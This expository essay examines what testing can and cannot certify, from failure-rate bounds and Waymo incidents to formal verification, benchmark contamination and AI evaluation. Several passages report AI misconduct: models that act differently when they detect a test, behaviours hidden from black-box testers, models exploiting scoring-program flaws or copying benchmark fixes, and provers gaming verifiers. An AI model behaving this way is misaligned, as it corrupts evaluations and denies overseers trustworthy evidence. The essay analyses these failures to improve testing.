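The formulas can allow for a limited difference between the test and actual use. If no kind of case is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate on test cases. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit is 3k/n instead of 3/n. A tester who thinks some conditions may be ten times as common in use as in the test therefore needs ten times as many trials to certify the same limit.

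Large differences quickly make the certificate worthless. Imagine that a driverless car completes 1,000 test drives without a failure, ten of them in snow. For someone whose driving resembles the test, the upper limit is 0.3 percent per drive. Someone who drives only in snow can rely on just the ten snowy drives, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. (The cities in Waymo's record have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison with human drivers also leaves out motorways.)

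Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong a tester can be when a condition is rare in the test and common in use. Let ε be the condition's share of test cases and δ its share of cases in use. One system is safe everywhere, and another behaves identically except under this condition, where its expected loss is higher by L. The tester runs m randomly drawn cases and estimates the system's risk in use. Whatever method he uses, his average error for at least one of the two systems is at least

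(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that the condition never comes up in the test. If it occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases will miss it with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90 percent. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the tester needs (ln 20)/ε cases, where ε is the condition's frequency, or about 30,000 here. This is the same calculation as for a clean record, with the condition's frequency in place of the failure rate.

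Suppose half of the cases in use involve the condition and the unsafe system always fails under it, so that δ is 1/2 and L is 1. The unsafe system then fails in 50 percent of cases in use, and the safe system never fails, but in nine trials out of ten the tester sees the same answers from both. Any single estimate of the failure rate after such a trial is at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. The formula guarantees an average error of at least 11 points, so it is somewhat cautious.

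Srivastava's work is a single-author preprint, but the bound for random sampling follows from a few elementary steps that a reader can check. A second, much weaker bound covers testers who choose each case in light of the earlier answers. It is (εL/4) · (1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points in the same example. The proof scatters the dangerous cases at random, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test. It therefore doesn't show that a tester who looks for trouble would miss a condition that is common in use. A tester who knows that customers drive in snow can test the car in snow, and the formula for random sampling no longer applies. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, a system can have hidden behaviours that no efficient black-box tester could find.

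Srivastava also considers testers who can look inside the system with a probe, a tool that detects whether the dangerous condition is active. With a good probe, whose error rates add up to 20 percent, about 62,000 cases from actual use are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. But a tester who has random cases from actual use can usually run the system on them and average the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, he needs only about 740 cases to get the same precision and confidence this way. A probe is more useful when he can't get such cases or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

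Testers can't deliberately sample a condition they haven't thought of, and some conditions are hard to reproduce. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested is an extreme case, since no ordinary test can show how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Averages can also hide how a system performs in a known but rare condition. Waymo's low crash rate didn't show how its cars behave around school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off.

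Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes federal investigators' preliminary findings on an incident in Austin. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus whose red lights were flashing and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed. In this case, the system that needed testing included the remote assistant as well as the car.

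Waymo had already changed its software to prevent its cars from illegally passing stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road-safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the change had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. To show with 95 percent confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with them without a violation. Miles on empty roads wouldn't count toward that total, and a further change to the software could mean starting the count again.

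## When can a weak tester check a stronger learner's work?

In some tasks, fixed rules connect the answers, so a mistake in one place conflicts with answers elsewhere. A tester who knows the rules can find such mistakes with a few random checks, even in work he could not have done himself. Other tasks lack these connections. A car that drives well on dry roads, for example, can still fail in snow.

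### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a supplier has to multiply two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. He delivers a third matrix, C, and claims it is the product. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Faster methods take fewer, but every known one still needs substantially more than n² for large matrices.

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that takes only about n² steps a round:

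1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if this list differs from the one in step 2.

If C is correct and the arithmetic is exact, the two lists always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Rounding errors could make them differ. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, and each round does this three times, so a round takes 3 million multiplications when n is 1,000.

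For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier has written 51 instead of 50. If the tosses give r = (0, 1), the tester gets (22, 50) in step 2 and (22, 51) in step 3, so he rejects. If they give (1, 0), he gets (19, 43) both times and misses the error.

The tester misses a wrong product at most half the time. If an entry in column j is wrong, then once all the coins except the j-th have landed, changing the j-th toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two lists in that entry's row, so the gap cannot be zero for both results. After k independent rounds, the chance of missing the error every time is at most 1/2ᵏ, which is below one in a million for 20 rounds.

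Those 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications. For the same work, the tester could instead recompute 60,000 of the million entries, at 1,000 multiplications each. If only one entry were wrong, he would have a 6 percent chance of finding it.

The check works even if the supplier knows the method and has unlimited computing power, as long as he delivers C before the tester tosses the coins that determine r. If he knew r in advance, he could write a wrong matrix that gives the right list. Sandroni's theorem doesn't help him, because it applies to tests that must pass a true expert whatever process generates the data, and here A and B determine one correct answer.

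### Testing a function on a few inputs

Freivalds' check covers one output. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a way to test a program that has to answer correctly on a vast number of inputs. In the simplest case, each input x is a string of n zeros and ones, and the program's answer f(x) is 0 or 1. Adding two strings means adding them position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. The function f is *linear* if

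f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all x and y. Such a function always adds up the digits in some fixed set of positions.

In each round, the tester picks x and y at random, asks the program for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks the equation. A linear function always passes. Later research showed that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of inputs, a round fails with probability at least δ. A function that passes 99 percent of rounds in the long run therefore agrees with some linear function on at least 99 percent of inputs. By the rule of three, 300 rounds without a failure are enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that f agrees this closely with a linear function. This takes 900 queries, even when n is 100 and there are about 10³⁰ inputs, and the tester doesn't need to know any right answers.

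The tester can then get reliable answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. To find the value at x, he picks a random string r, asks for f(r) and f(x + r), and adds the two answers. Since r + r is zero, the sum is the right value at x if both answers are right. Each query on its own is a random string, so if the program is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, both answers are right with probability at least 98 percent. The majority answer from five such attempts is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. This holds for every x, including those the program always gets wrong, whereas a holdout test limits only the share of such inputs.

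The linearity test doesn't show that the program computes the right linear function, since a program that always answers 0 passes every time. But a linear function is determined by its values on the n strings that contain a single 1, so a tester who knows the right answers for those strings can compare them with the program's corrected answers. The program's answer to each query also must not depend on earlier queries, since a program that adapts its answers could satisfy the equation each time without computing any fixed function.

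None of this works for an arbitrary function. Suppose the right answers come from a table of 10³⁰ coin tosses. If the program gets 300 random entries right, the tester can still conclude that it is probably wrong on less than 1 percent of the table. But the tosses are independent, so he can't use the entries he has seen to find or correct the wrong answers. Rain forecasting is closer to this case. Physics connects one day's weather with the next, but no known equation recovers the right forecast for Monday from the right forecasts for two randomly chosen days.

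### When the supplier proves that his model is good

The airport can measure a model's risk on a holdout set without help. But that measurement alone can't show whether a supplier is right to claim that no other model of the same kind would do much better. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced *PAC (probably approximately correct) verification*, in which an untrusted supplier has to prove this claim. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) motivates such a check by noting that training a modern model takes too much data and computation to repeat.

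The tester has a random sample of his own and exchanges messages with the supplier, as in an interactive proof. He ends by accepting a model h or rejecting the supplier. An honest supplier should nearly always succeed. Whatever a dishonest one does, the tester should rarely accept a model that violates

R(h) ≤ min R(h′) + ε,

where the minimum is over all models h′ in a stated class.

One class of rules warns of ice whenever the temperature is below some threshold. The supplier's rule uses a threshold of 0 degrees, and the manager finds that it is wrong on 10 percent of nights. To show that no threshold is much better, the supplier points to two groups of nights. On 8 percent of nights it is colder than −4 degrees but the runway stays dry, and on another 8 percent the temperature is between −4 and 0 and ice forms. A threshold of −4 or higher gives a false warning on every night in the first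 group, and a lower one misses the ice on every night in the second. Every threshold is therefore wrong on at least 8 percent of nights, so the supplier's is within 2 percentage points of the best. To check this, the manager only has to confirm the two percentages.

With one threshold, this saves little, because a threshold is easy to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a class with d separate thresholds, one for each of d kinds of case. Learning all of them takes data proportional to d, but verifying them takes data proportional to only about √d, apart from logarithmic factors. If d grows a hundredfold, the learner needs a hundred times as much data and the tester about ten times as much. The supplier sends a list of how common each group of cases is, and the tester can check the whole list at once by counting how often two of his cases fall into the same group. Such coincidences appear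 long before he has seen every group, just as two people in a class of 23 probably share a birthday.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which verifying takes as much data as learning, again apart from a logarithmic factor. In 2022, Saachi Mutreja and Shafer proved that the tester always needs roughly √d examples or more, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

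A supplier can also help the tester by finding out which readings matter. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* includes a method for rules that depend on only k of n yes-or-no readings, when all combinations of readings are equally common. The number of examples the tester needs grows with 2ᵏ but doesn't depend on n, so he needs no more examples even if there are thousands of irrelevant readings.

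*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds that PAC verification is closely related to testing whether data match a given distribution as far as limited observers can tell. It also defines a version of PAC verification in which an honest supplier must succeed only when the cases follow an assumed distribution, while a dishonest one must fail on a wider range of distributions. That idea comes from research on learning algorithms that test their own assumptions.

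### Turning an assumption into a test

Many fast learning algorithms are guaranteed to work only if the data follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian (bell curve) in many dimensions. Users usually can't confirm this. In *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022), Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan pair the algorithm with a tester that checks the data first. If the assumption is true, the tester must accept with probability at least 3/4. For any data source the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a model whose error is within ε of the best in the class. Repeating the test makes a wrong verdict as unlikely as the user wants.

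The tester often can't establish that the assumption is true, and doesn't have to. Suppose somebody draws a very long list of points from a Gaussian distribution and then produces data by picking from the list at random. This source is not Gaussian, since it can produce only the points on the list, but nobody can tell that from the data until a point comes up twice.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main positive result is about *halfspaces*, rules that output yes when a weighted sum of the readings exceeds a threshold. Their tester checks whether the averages of the readings, and of products of several readings, are close to those of a Gaussian. If they are, the learning algorithm's guarantee holds even if the data aren't Gaussian. For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of readings, but the exponent grows roughly like 1/ε⁴, so high accuracy is impractical. Later tester-learners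 are faster but guarantee only an error within a constant multiple of the best halfspace's error.

The main negative result covers *convex sets*, regions that contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. Suppose the data are drawn from a fixed list of random points, each labeled yes or no by a coin toss. In many dimensions, such a list can be exponentially long and still have no point lying between the others. Some convex set then contains exactly the yes points, so the algorithm must come within ε of perfection or the tester must reject the data. The algorithm can't predict the labels of points it hasn't seen. The tester can't reject either, because until a point repeats, the data look exactly like Gaussian data with random labels, which it must accept. Any tester-learner pair for convex sets therefore needs an amount of data exponential in the number of readings n, while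 an ordinary algorithm that assumes the data are Gaussian runs in time closer to 2 to the power √n. The argument doesn't apply to halfspaces because they cannot label a long list in every possible way.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes rapid progress since then and calls such algorithms "self-certifying". One extension covers models that are used on data that differ from their training data. The airport might have summer readings with known outcomes and winter readings without them. The algorithm either returns a model that will do well in winter or declines, and it must return one if the readings have the same distribution in both seasons. It still has to assume that a single rule in the class works well in both, because the winter readings alone can't show whether the same pressure now means snow.

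### Proving each answer

PAC verification and testable learning certify a model's average performance, but a user may need to know whether a particular answer is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum train models to supply a certificate for each answer. A *self-proving* model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. The program very rarely accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question or model.

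Researchers trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 91 and 35, it should answer 7 and also give the integers 2 and −5. The verifier checks that 7 divides both 91 and 35, and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7. If the model had answered 1, no two integers would have passed the check, because every such combination of 91 and 35 is a multiple of 7. The trained model could prove most of its answers, but it failed to prove some that were correct.

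The user doesn't need to trust the training, because it affects only how often the model produces a valid proof. A poor model wastes the user's time but doesn't mislead him. A valid proof for one pair of numbers doesn't guarantee that the model will produce one for the next pair. To estimate how often it will, the tester still needs random sampling.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies a harder case, in which the verifier is also a neural network and learns to question more powerful provers. This extends the approach to tasks for which nobody has written a verification program, but a trained verifier can have blind spots that a prover learns to exploit. AI graders of ordinary written proofs also aren't always consistent. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two openly available models grade the same proofs up to seven times, and the share of proofs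 on which a model always gave the same verdict fell slowly as the number of gradings grew.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which every step follows from explicit rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step in the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, mostly the work of an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

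Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean version, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Experts have to read those one by one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

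OpenAI published results on roughly 9 percent of the approximately 4,000 problems the model had attempted. A Lean proof is valid however many failures came before it, but outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model is good at without seeing the ones it failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those problems.

#### What the Lean check covers

A Lean check certifies the formal statement, which may differ from the written paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a Lean version of a faulty proof. The proof was for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof, so the theorem was certified although the written argument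 was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves less. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, provided that the formal statement matches the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate has to check the paper.

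Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general even harder than the halting problem. People can still check a particular translation, often much faster than they could check the proof, since they need to read only the theorem and its definitions. But they have to use their own judgement, because Lean can't determine what the mathematicians meant.

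All these methods work only if the tester can say exactly what a correct answer is, or at least how to score one. This is easy for matrix products and common divisors and sometimes possible for software, although a program can satisfy its written specification and still do harm that the specification didn't rule out. An airport manager could require a proof that a schedule for gritting lorries covers every runway by five in the morning, but couldn't require a similar proof that a 30 percent chance of ice is the right forecast, because the manager has no formula for the true chance to check it against.

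## Do AI benchmark scores show the ability they are named for?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, usually against an answer key. Developers usually report the share of tasks that a model gets right. The benchmark is usually named after an ability, such as coding or mathematical reasoning. A high score shows this ability only if the way the model found its answers also works on other tasks of the same kind.

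### A stored table of answers

A program can pass any fixed finite test by looking up the answers. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) applies this to the Turing test, in which a judge types messages to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The judge can type only finitely many things in an hour. Block imagines programmers who write a sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then to everything the judge might say next, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine only has to look up the reply that matches the conversation so far. It would pass every one-hour test, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

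Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Nobody could build his machine, but he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a logically possible counterexample is enough for that. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. The size of the machine's table matters a great deal to a tester, who needs evidence more than a definition.

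With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible 20-word questions. Block cites George Miller's estimate that about 10³⁰ English sentences of that length are grammatical. A language model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if each answer took only one bit to store, the model could hold answers to only about one in 60 million billion of the grammatical questions. If it sensibly answers most of 100 grammatical questions drawn at random, it almost certainly isn't looking up stored answers.

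Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, answers Block along these lines. Like the verifier in an interactive proof, his judge asks random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error. Shieber credits a system with a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. The judge draws k series at random and passes the system if it handles at least three quarters of them. By Shieber's formula, a system below the halfway mark passes with probability at most e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 when k is 100. (The exact probability is below one in a million.)

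The size of a lookup table that covers half of all conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that the observable universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are more than 10²⁰⁰ conversations of 670 characters, which take less than a minute to speak. A table that fits in the universe therefore could not reliably pass a test of that length.

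The judge must be able to ask any question and keep it secret until he asks it. If he stays with topics that the system's makers have prepared, he is giving what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", and a reader of the transcript can't tell it from a real test. The system also mustn't get outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other.

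Real examiners are much more predictable than Shieber's judge. If 90 percent of their questions come from a list of a million common ones, a table of answers to those questions will score 90 percent. Shieber's argument also rules out only machines that look up stored answers. A calculator with enough digits can add any two 20-digit numbers without a table, although there are about 10⁴⁰ such sums. Nobody would credit it with mathematical insight. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether another argument shows that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

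### What carries over from forecasting

Sandroni's theorem doesn't imply that an ignorant model can pass a mathematics exam, because each question has only one right answer. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get 25 right on average and has practically no chance of getting 60. The theorem is more relevant to forecasting tournaments, where entrants assign probabilities to the outcomes of an unknown process.

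A model can pass a public benchmark with a simpler trick, which is to memorize the answers. Sandroni's forecaster needed a clever strategy because he knew how the manager would mark the forecasts but didn't know the weather. If a model is trained on text from the web, its training data may include both the benchmark's questions and their answers, so it may be able to answer from memory.

The remedy is to fix the model first and then draw new questions that can't be in its training data. Freivalds' check of a matrix product follows the same order, since the tester makes his random choices after the supplier has delivered the answer. If the examiner draws the questions at random from the kind he cares about, the usual margins of error apply. Adding more published questions may not help at all, because the training data may include every one of them.

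### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 problems that people reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. It passes if the repaired code passes tests that the model can't see. However, the human fixes are publicly available on the web.

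OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how the company became suspicious of its own model, GPT-5.2, after it solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter with a particular name that the problem description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

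OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to get details from each model. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and in the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models could reproduce the human-written repair or the exact wording of the report for some of the problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini could recite details of the repair.

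This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the problems. It doesn't establish how many, since a model may have learned from a text that it can't recite. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on problems they had been trained on, but gave no estimate of how many points this added to their scores.

The same audit found mistakes in the marking. OpenAI selected 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the report never mentioned, such as the name of a function, so they rejected working repairs. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

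The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the problems except these would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so a model could gain less than 3 points more without guessing or remembering what the tests required.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these (27.4 percent of the benchmark) to be broken, and software engineers judged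 249 (34.1 percent) to be broken. The other 445 tasks did not get this review, so the true share may be higher. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports checking the whole set and finding between 15 and 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, since some of the tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. If a model passes 80.3 percent of the tasks and 27.4 percent are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 14.4 percent. Weak tests were the main fault in only 4.1 percent of tasks according to the agents and 9.4 percent according to the engineers, so they can't explain all of these passes.

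Some models may not have needed to memorize the solutions, because they could look them up during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the fix from the project's record of past changes.

### New versions of old questions

An examiner who suspects memorisation can rewrite the questions. If a model scores lower on new versions that are no harder, it probably relied on having seen the old ones. However, it is hard to keep the difficulty the same. The first models tested on SWE-Bench Pro solved less than a quarter of its tasks, when the best models were solving three quarters or more of SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks were also designed to be harder, so the two scores alone don't show how much of the difference came from memory.

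*KLEAR* (2026) varies the difficulty of questions while keeping the required knowledge fixed. It rewrites questions from Korean benchmarks at three levels, A1, A2 and A3, so that they need the same facts but require the model to do more with them. On the 30 questions that had a version at every level, none of the eight models tested did better on A3 than on A2. This is weaker evidence than eight independent confirmations would be, because all the models answered the same 30 questions, and a few unusually hard ones would have lowered every score.

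For the three Korean models in the study, failure to apply knowledge accounted for 37 percent of the errors on A1, 60 percent on A2 and 77 percent on A3, while the share due to missing knowledge fell from 42 to 14 percent. When the researchers supplied the necessary facts, seven of the eight models got at least 83 percent right on A2, but scores on A3 still ranged from 63 to 94 percent. A benchmark that mostly asks for facts would therefore overstate how well these models can use them.

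### Questions that certify understanding in people

Teachers also draw broad conclusions about people from short exams. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and may fail for machines. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them.

They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as a valid use (1) or an invalid one (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions S such that any person whose interpretation agrees with f* on S must agree with it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f* on a keystone but not everywhere. The name comes from the fake villages of Russian legend.

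A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose that everyone who misunderstands this either thinks the pattern is 5, 8 and 5 or accepts any poem of three lines. A teacher can then test a pupil by asking whether a single poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku. A pupil who says no has neither misconception, and so must understand the concept. But a machine might also say no because it follows the rule "5, 7 and 5, unless the poem mentions snow", and the teacher would wrongly conclude that it understands. Like "grue", this rule agrees with the right one on everything the teacher has checked but differs elsewhere.

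A keystone for people therefore shows that a machine understands a concept only if the machine can't misunderstand it in ways that people never do. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts its score on other questions from the same source. But it doesn't follow that the model can do everything else that a person with that score could do.

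"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models that can define a concept fail to use it. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then checked whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. In a separate automatic test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and graded the answers. A model failed this test if it graded an answer as wrong after setting out to write a correct one, or the reverse.

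| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Actual share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |
| Grade one's own answers to related questions | 0.62 | about 31% |

The two columns differ for tasks where the model had only two options. Guessing is wrong half the time in such tasks, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the failure rate to make guessing count as 1. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, another post on LessWrong, objects that this inflates the figures and makes the tables confusing. The doubling matters most for the 0.62, which the researchers present as a lower bound. The bound is on the doubled rate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that models fail at least 62 percent of the time.

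A more serious problem is that the study had no human comparison group. It relies on mistakes that the researchers believe nobody who understood the concept would make. But many students can recite a definition and then fail to apply it, and according to the same post, people show this gap too, even if it is smaller. If so, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to address this by also requiring several correct classifications before they counted a concept as apparently understood. The models improved only modestly, but the standard was strict. A model then had to answer ten further questions correctly, and one that is right 95 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

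The results also varied widely between models. When models judged examples they had produced themselves, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the gap between explaining and doing to the design of language models, and gives the example of models that correctly explain how to compare decimals and then compare 9.9 and 9.11 incorrectly. The large difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini makes it less plausible that this design sets a fixed limit. All these models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The logical point about keystones still applies to those systems because it doesn't depend on the rates.

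### What the questions leave out

Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. A test can lack it even if every question is new and the answer key is perfect, because the questions may cover only part of the ability. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compared language models with human experts in mathematical modelling contests, where contestants turn a practical problem into mathematics and solve it. The models scored highest on identifying and formulating the problem, and steadily lower on the later stages. A benchmark that stopped after the formulation would make them look much better at modelling than they are.

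Such omissions are hard to see from a list of questions. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for them with sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into thousands of recognisable concepts. The study checked which concepts a benchmark's questions activated and found relevant ones that none of them did. It also found that a model did best on concepts related to programming and eagerness to help, and among the worst on polite refusal and setting boundaries. A test of an assistant's conduct would therefore give too high a score if it contained few requests that the assistant ought to refuse.

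Tests can also underrate a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test because she doesn't understand the wording of a question. Similarly, a model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. In comparisons with machines, people often get instructions and practice rounds that the models don't.

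### One model, several scores

To take most tests, a language model needs a *harness*, or scaffold, which is software that presents the tasks, carries out the model's actions and controls which parts of its earlier work the model can see. According to the research group Epoch AI, the scaffold affects the score on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's capabilities do.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, is an extreme example of how a score can depend on the harness as well as the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model got 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both scores are genuine. The first is better for comparing Astra with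 another company's model, because the harness is the same for both. A customer who will use OpenAI's features learns more from the second, at least about puzzles like these.

The choice of tasks can limit a score in a similar way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take on each task and estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model would complete half the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its collection take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Even if a model completed all five, a tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it succeeds on more than 55 percent of such tasks. With one failure, this limit would drop to 34 percent, which is below half, so the tester could no longer tell whether the model's time horizon is above 16 hours.

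METR also has to decide how to score runs in which a model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored these runs, and it did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people eight hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if the tester leaves those runs out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 percent, so on these tasks alone it would be below eight hours if cheating counts as failure and above eight hours otherwise.

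None of the three methods is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to hand over work and trust the result, but it may underrate what the model can do, since the model might have solved the task if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat on the tasks that are hardest for them. To find out how it would have done, the tester would have to fix the scoring program and run those tasks again.

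## Can testing show that an AI system is safe?

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it could do serious harm and how likely it is to do so. Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they give much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Tests of a model's behaviour can also mislead, because the model may act differently when it detects a test.

### Proving an ability and proving its absence

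If a model breaks into a well-protected computer even once, that shows it can, because a break-in takes too many correct steps to happen by luck. The tester only has to make sure that the success was genuine, for instance by checking that the model used an unpublished flaw and so can't have learned the method from its training data.

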